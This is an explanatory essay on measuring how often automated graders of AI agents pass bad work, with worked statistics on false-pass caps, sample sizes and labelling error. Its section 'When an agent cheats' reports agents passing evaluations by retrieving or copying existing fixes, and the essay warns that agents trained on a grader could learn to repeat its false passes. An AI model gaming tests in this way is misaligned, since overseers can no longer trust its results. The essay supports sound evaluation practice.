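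About a third of Claude Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches failed the maintainers' tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*. The crash check therefore had a pass precision of about two thirds. The newest of the three Claude generations in the study stopped about 90% of the crashes and passed the maintainers' tests on about 61% of the bugs, so about 39% of its patches were bad. If every patch that passed those tests also stopped the crash, about 29% of all its patches were bad but passed the crash check. The false-pass rate, the share of bad patches that passed the check, would then be 29 ÷ 39, or about 74%.

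These figures use the maintainers' tests as the ground truth, but the tests may reject some acceptable patches. They can check a project's conventions and intended design as well as its security, so some of the 29% may be safe patches that the maintainers would have written differently.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests each fix on many inputs that trigger the same fault, rather than relying on the maintainers' tests alone. It also runs ordinary inputs and compares the program's behaviour with that of a version containing a fix checked by hand. Across 11 agents, checking only whether the original crash had stopped inflated the share of solved tasks by a factor of 1.83 on average. The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks. They passed 75% to 82% of tasks when tested on several crashing inputs, and roughly half when the tests of ordinary behaviour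 were added.

If an agent stops the original crash in 97 of 100 tasks but properly repairs the fault in only 50, at least 47 of its 50 bad patches pass the crash check. That is a false-pass rate of at least 94%, so for the best agents the check passes almost every patch, good or bad. PatchBench makes such errors more likely by selecting faults whose proper fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. Its rates therefore apply to difficult faults, and simpler ones would probably produce fewer false passes.

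Le and colleagues call a patch that hides a fault and breaks a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because the developers believe they have solved the problem. For a team that installs patches automatically, this implies a cost ratio well above 1, so the additional tests will often be worth a few false fails.

### When an agent cheats

Some of the agents in the Northwestern study passed by finding an existing fix. Help Net Security describes one that searched the web and retrieved the project's own fix within its first four tool calls, and another that copied a related fix from the project's history almost line by line. Such patches might pass every test and be good to install. A maintainer who wants a working patch would call that a correct pass, but a researcher testing whether the agent can repair an unknown fault would call it a false pass.

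METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimated in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. METR considers neither estimate robust.

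The outputs were the same in both calculations, and only the label for cheating changed. A more accurate test script would not remove the difference, because a script can grade the result correctly without detecting how the agent obtained it. To count runs with cheating as failures, a developer needs a grader that reads the transcript, along with reference labels that specify which shortcuts are acceptable.

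## Setting a limit on false passes and testing whether a grader meets it

A team may not be able to estimate the harm from a false pass, such as a patch with a hidden security fault, but it may know how often it could tolerate one. It can then cap the false-pass rate, discard every grader that exceeds the cap, and choose the remaining grader with the lowest false-fail rate. This is the Neyman-Pearson rule, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who chose between statistical tests the same way in 1933.

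### Choosing a grader under a cap

L has a false-pass rate of 16% and a false-fail rate of 4%, S has the reverse, and both of M's rates are 12%.

| Cap on the false-pass rate | Graders that meet it | Choice | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | S | S | 16% |
| 12% | S, M | M | 12% |
| 20% | L, S, M | L | 4% |

M is the best single option under a 12% cap, although no cost ratio favours it, because the cap rules out L entirely instead of just counting its extra false passes against it. A team could do better than M by sending a random two thirds of runs to L and the rest to S, which would keep the false-pass rate at 12% but lower the false-fail rate to 8%.

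A cap on false passes works well when the limit comes from outside the team, such as from a contract or a safety policy. It also suits an agent whose success rate is unknown or changing, because the calculation doesn't use that rate. If people's time is scarce, the team can cap false fails instead. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes reviewers who can inspect false alarms on at most 5% of acceptable submissions. The developer sets the threshold so that the false-fail rate stays near 5%, then reports what share of defects the grader catches.

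However, a cap on the false-pass rate doesn't limit the number of false passes. In 1,000 runs, S passes 20 bad ones if the agent fails half the time and four if it fails a tenth of the time. Lowering the rate further also earns no credit once a grader meets the cap, and a grader that fails every output meets any cap.

A cap still implies how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. Choosing S over L to meet a 5% cap lowers expected cost only if a false pass costs more than 1 false fail when half of the runs succeed, more than 9 when 90% succeed, and more than 99 when 99% succeed. So if a team keeps the same cap as its agent improves, it rejects more good runs for each false pass it avoids. If the team mainly cares how many bad outputs it releases, it should cap false passes per 1,000 outputs instead.

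### How many failures a cap requires

A false pass can occur only when an output truly fails, so a labelled set with 10,000 successes and 20 failures gives a very poor estimate of the false-pass rate.

If the true false-pass rate is a, the chance of seeing no false passes in m independent failures is (1 − a)^m. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or roughly 3 ÷ m

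If a grader makes no false passes on 59 agent failures, the upper limit on its false-pass rate is about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 agent failures with no false passes, and more if the grader makes any.

| False passes found | Failures needed to show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

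The smallest test for a 5% cap, which uses 59 failures and allows no false passes, often rejects good graders. A grader with a true false-pass rate of 1% has a 45% chance of making at least one false pass and being rejected. With 208 failures and up to five false passes allowed, the same grader would be accepted about 98% of the time. The developer should fix the number of failures and the number of false passes allowed in advance. Adding failures until the upper limit falls below the cap would accept too many bad graders.

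Rosset and colleagues reported a false-pass rate of 1% for the Universal Verifier on 140 runs. Their rounded figures imply that about 59 of the runs failed (between 54 and 63), so the verifier made fewer than one false pass on average each time it graded the set. The upper limit on its false-pass rate is about 5% if it made none and 8% if it made one. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require about five times as many failed runs.

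Even these limits are too favourable for a verifier tuned on the same runs. Jarmak recommends choosing a threshold on one set of data and reporting its performance on another, with all variants of a task in the same set. On the 89 failures that Browserbase's annotators labelled, the verifier averaged about seven false passes, which gives an upper limit of about 14% on its false-pass rate.

### An audit that found no false passes

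In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) audited the graders of LAMBDA, a data analysis agent, on 153 questions that each have a single number as the answer. A script first searched the agent's output for numbers and accepted the closest one if it was within 2% of the reference answer. If the script rejected the output, GPT-4o-mini read all of it, identified the intended answer, and allowed an error of 3%. One person then read the full transcript of every task and judged 72 answers right and 81 wrong.

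LAMBDA's answer was often hard to find among tables and suggestions for further work. When the script found no candidate numbers or more than three, the researchers sent a follow-up prompt asking for the number alone. They also estimated how each grader would have done without these prompts.

| Grader | Follow-up prompt | False passes (of 81 failures) | False fails (of 72 successes) |
|---|---|---|---|
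| Script using the last number in the output | yes | 0 | 53 (74%) |
| Script searching near the question's keywords | yes | 0 | 10 (14%) |
| Keyword script, then language model | yes | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| Keyword script | no | 0 | 55 (76%) |
| Keyword script, then language model | no | 0 | 47 (65%) |

All five options had no false passes in 81 failures, so the upper limit on each one's false-pass rate is 3.6%, which meets a 5% cap. The third is the best option under the Neyman-Pearson rule. The follow-up prompt made the biggest difference, which suggests that changing what the agent submits can reduce false fails more than changing the grader.

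Zheng and Hsu instead report a lower limit of 96% on pass precision, the share of passes that are right. They calculate it from the 70 passes in the third row but apply it to every grader. The script in the first row passed only 19 answers, so its lower limit is about 85%.

The annotator first judged the tasks from excerpts of up to 100 characters and could see the automated grades at that stage. These judgements matched the final labels on 136 of the 153 tasks (89%) and were more reliable for confirming wrong answers than right ones. Excerpts could therefore save time in a larger audit if someone reads the full transcript whenever a false pass seems possible.

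The labels are also less certain than their numerical form makes them look. In one task, the agent reported a one-sided p-value of 0.006 instead of the two-sided 0.012. The audit counts this as a failure, although the difference comes from the choice of method, not an arithmetic error.

### Sampling failures and near misses

Random sampling finds few failures when an agent usually succeeds. Jarmak describes a stream of 1,000 outputs with 950 routine passes, 30 borderline cases and 20 clear defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two clear defects, so if the grader missed one, the estimated share it catches would be 50 percentage points lower. She suggests labelling 40 outputs of each kind instead.

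A developer doesn't know which outputs truly fail before someone labels them, but can sample more heavily from groups likely to contain failures, such as hard tasks or outputs with low scores. The developer also needs to have some of the grader's ordinary passes labeled, because false passes are among them. Reviewing only the cases where two automated checks disagree would miss every mistake that both checks make.

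To estimate the rates in use, the developer scales each group's counts to its share of real outputs. The human check of ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday tasks by Koc and colleagues, shows how much this can matter. They sampled the grader's passes and fails separately, but in the full benchmark, 94% of verdicts on safety criteria (whether the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step) were passes.

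| Verdicts on safety criteria | In the sample | Scaled to 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | 81 | 906 |
| False passes | 3 | 34 |
| Correct fails | 10 | 35 |
| False fails | 7 | 25 |
| False-pass rate | 23% | 49% |
| False-fail rate | 8% | 3% |

After scaling, the grader appears to miss about half of the true safety failures, although 96% of the sampled passes were correct. This estimate is very rough, since sampling error in the three false passes alone means the miss rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 73%. A team that wants to cap false passes on safety criteria would need many more labelled failures than the 13 in this sample.

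Near misses, which are outputs that are sound apart from one fault, need the same treatment. Suppose a grader passes 1% of clear failures and 30% of near misses. Its false-pass rate is 15.5% on a test set where half of the failures are near misses. If only a tenth of the failures in use are near misses, the rate falls to 3.9%, which meets a 5% cap. The developer should still report the 30% separately, because retrying and training can make near misses more common.

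### Several runs of the same task

The confidence limits above assume that each failure gives independent information. Runs of the same task share a rubric or tests, so a loose test can produce a false pass on all of them, as in Iyengar's programming problems.

Agents also often get the same result when they repeat a task. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran agents five times on professional tasks and sorted each score into pass, partial or fail. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks produced more than one kind of result, and the rest gave the same result each time. The researchers measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the tasks by dividing the variance between tasks by the total variance.

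A developer can calculate the same share, ρ, for the grader's errors. With k failed runs per task:

effective number of failures = number of failures ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If 59 failures came from about 12 tasks with five runs each and ρ were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 20 independent failures. With no false passes, the upper limit would then be 14% instead of 5%. But a test with no false passes has no errors from which to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each task once, which gives 12 failures and an upper limit of 22%. A developer therefore learns more from labelling one run from each of many tasks than from labelling many runs of a few tasks.

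### When the reference label is wrong

If an annotator overlooks a fault that the grader catches, the test wrongly records a false fail, which worsens the grader's score. The table shows how labelling errors would change S's measured rates on 1,000 runs, half of which truly succeed.

| Labelling errors | Measured false-pass rate | Measured false-fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 16.0% |
| Annotators pass 10% of failures, independently of S | 4.0% | 23.3% |
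| Annotators pass 10% of failures, including all that S passes | 0% | 20.0% |
| Annotators fail 5% of successes, independently of S | 7.8% | 16.0% |

The third row is the most dangerous for a cap because, if annotators and S both accept an agent's confident report, the test would find no false passes. In the fourth row, S seems to break a 5% cap only because annotators rejected good work. This problem grows when successes are common. If 90% of runs truly succeeded, the same labelling errors would raise S's measured false-pass rate to 29%. A team should therefore re-examine every apparent false pass before rejecting a grader for exceeding a strict cap.

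Checking only the disagreements favours the grader, though. Any change to those labels moves them towards the grader's verdict, and mistakes the grader shares with the annotators stay hidden. The second reviewer should also see a random sample of cases where the grader and annotator agreed, without knowing either verdict. Jarmak advises keeping each annotator's original label and the rubric version alongside the final label, so that later reviewers can see what changed.

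Scores stored by a benchmark can also be wrong. When Sediqin and colleagues reran a benchmark's own grading code on saved outputs, some recorded passes scored zero. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four of their conditions: the grading code reproduced the pass, the answer came from traceable work, the agent made no serious false claim, and repeated runs gave the same result. A pass that doesn't meet the last condition may still be correct, since an unreliable agent can succeed once, so the 19 can't be read as the number of correct labels.

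### Comparing faulty runs with their clean originals

A developer can avoid human labelling by adding a known fault to a correct run. Mohammadi (2026) did this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled each request correctly, and Mohammadi then changed one step in copies of its runs to produce 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types. Graders marked these alongside 100 clean runs.

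Four of the fault types don't change the agent's final reply. For example, an agent might issue a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the reply failed between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It could not have detected the faults, because its input contained no trace of them, and it failed the matching clean runs just as often.

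Mohammadi's paired measure exposes this:

paired difference = share of faulty runs that the grader fails − share of their clean originals that it fails

This is Youden's J calculated on matched pairs, and it was zero for these four fault types. Calculating J from all the clean runs would be misleading, because the grader's fail rate on clean runs varied with the type of request. It failed 33% of clean runs overall, but 13 of the 17 full-price refunds and none of the 50 requests with an expired refund window, a non-refundable item or another customer's order. Some faults can only occur in runs that issue a refund, and the grader failed many of those runs even when they were clean. Subtracting the overall 33% from the highest rate, 76%, would give a J of 0.43 for a grader that did not detect the fault.

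The table shows the results for all six fault types.

| Grader | Faulty runs failed | Clean runs failed | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, reply only | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The smallest model has a false-pass rate of 1%, so it would meet a 5% cap, but it fails nearly every run. The larger model, when told to check every step, failed all 200 runs with an unchanged reply and none of the clean ones. Mohammadi warns that 100 clean runs are too few for a production system, since the true false-fail rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs had faults and the false-fail rate were 3.6%, only 55% of the runs the grader failed would have faults.

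To test whether a paired difference could be due to chance, a developer counts only the pairs in which the two verdicts differ. If the grader can't detect the fault, it is equally likely to fail only the faulty run or only the clean one. When the fault was an invented promise in the agent's reply, the larger model, checking every step, failed nine of the 50 faulty runs and none of their originals. If the grader couldn't detect this fault, a nine-to-none split in either direction would have a probability of 1 in 256 under an exact McNemar test.

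Even so, eight of the nine runs the grader caught contained the same sentence, an offer of a voucher. It caught only one of the 42 runs with the other three sentences. A small p-value does not mean that the grader would catch a different invented promise.

Both the instructions and the evidence affected the results. When the larger model saw every step, its paired difference on the four types with an unchanged reply was 1.00 if it was told to check every step and 0.69 if it was told to judge only the reply.

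A test with inserted faults shows whether a grader can detect those faults, but doesn't measure its false-pass rate in use. Mohammadi also had a language model handle 60 requests itself. A rule-based check found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking grader marked only six of them as fails, compared with 44 of the 50 runs with an inserted early stop.

### From criteria to whole tasks

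Many benchmarks check a grader on individual criteria but pass a piece of work only if it meets all of them. The chance of a false fail therefore grows with the number of criteria. If errors are independent and occur at MKA's rates (7.1% false passes and 2.1% false fails per criterion), the grader fails work that meets all n criteria with probability 1 − 0.979^n. If the work misses exactly one criterion, the grader passes it with probability 0.071 × 0.979^(n − 1).

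| Criteria | Perfect work failed | Work with one fault passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 16% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 35% | 4.7% |
| 50 | 65% | 2.5% |

A grader that leans towards false passes on single criteria therefore becomes strict on whole tasks. If errors are independent, keeping the false-fail rate for a 20-criterion task at 5% requires a rate of about 0.26% per criterion. The grader fails less perfect work if its errors tend to occur on the same pieces of work. In the extreme case, where it wrongly fails either every criterion or none, it fails only 2.1% of perfect work.

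ShellBench has this mismatch, with a median of 7.5 criteria per task. Its human check found a false-fail rate of 7.9%, which probably overstates the rate in ordinary use because the sample includes a larger share of the grader's fails than the benchmark does. Even at 3% per criterion, flawless work on a task with eight criteria would fail about 22% of the time. The three leading models passed 61% to 63% of attempts, so their true success rates could be considerably higher, but calculating them would require human verdicts on whole tasks.

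One criterion can also decide most of a task's verdicts. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant and name the files that support the choice. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because it did not name the required files. If the grader misread that criterion, it could wrongly fail up to 62% of the attempts.

The same work can also get different verdicts on different occasions. When Koc and colleagues had the grader mark the same 40 submissions several times, it gave conflicting verdicts on six.

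Some benchmarks use a less brittle rule. *EverydayBench* (2026) passes a task if the overall score is at least 85% and no part of the rubric scores below 3. *MyPCBench* (2026) reports both a weighted score and whether the work met every criterion.

But tolerating a failed criterion can let many real faults through. If a 20-criterion task could pass with one failed criterion, a grader with MKA's rates would fail only 7% of perfect work but pass 69% of work with one true fault. That is acceptable only if the fault is minor. For serious faults, a team could keep the strict rule and have a person check work that fails exactly one criterion. Under the same assumptions, that person would review about 81% of the perfect work that the grader fails.

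### A worked report for grader S

Suppose a company wants to use S to decide which refunds its agent can issue without human review. It labels 1,000 runs, one per task, of which half are successes, and compares the verdicts of S and L. It also labels 300 random runs from ordinary use and finds that 270 succeeded.

| Labelled runs | Truly passes | Truly fails |
|---|---|---|
| **S passes** | 420 | 20 |
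| **S fails** | 80 | 480 |

| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A pass issues the refund; a fail sends the case to an employee | |
| False-pass rate | 20 of 500, or 4.0% | 2.5% to 6.1% |
| False-fail rate | 80 of 500, or 16.0% | 12.9% to 19.5% |
| True success rate in the labelled set | 50%, by design | |
| True success rate in use | 270 of 300, or 90% | 86% to 93% |
| Expected errors in 1,000 runs in use | 4 false passes and 144 false fails | |
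| Break-even cost ratio against L in use | 9 | about 5 to 16 |

The interval for the break-even ratio treats the errors of S and L as independent, so a paired analysis might narrow it. If a wrong refund costs the company about 25 times as much as an unnecessary check by an employee, S is the better choice. If it costs ten times as much, the labelled runs are too few to show which grader is cheaper. If it costs more than 189 times as much, sending every case to an employee would cost less than using S.

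If the company had set a 5% cap instead, the existing runs would not be enough to show that S meets it. S's observed false-pass rate is 4.0%, but the one-sided 95% upper limit is 5.8%. At the same observed rate, the company would need about 1,300 failed runs to show that the true rate is below 5%. The existing runs are enough to show that S meets a 6% cap.

The report should also describe what the 20 false passes have in common, since the agent could learn to repeat them if the company later used S for training. The company should record the versions of S's model, prompt and rubric with these results and, as Jarmak advises, repeat the test whenever the model, rubric or type of task changes.
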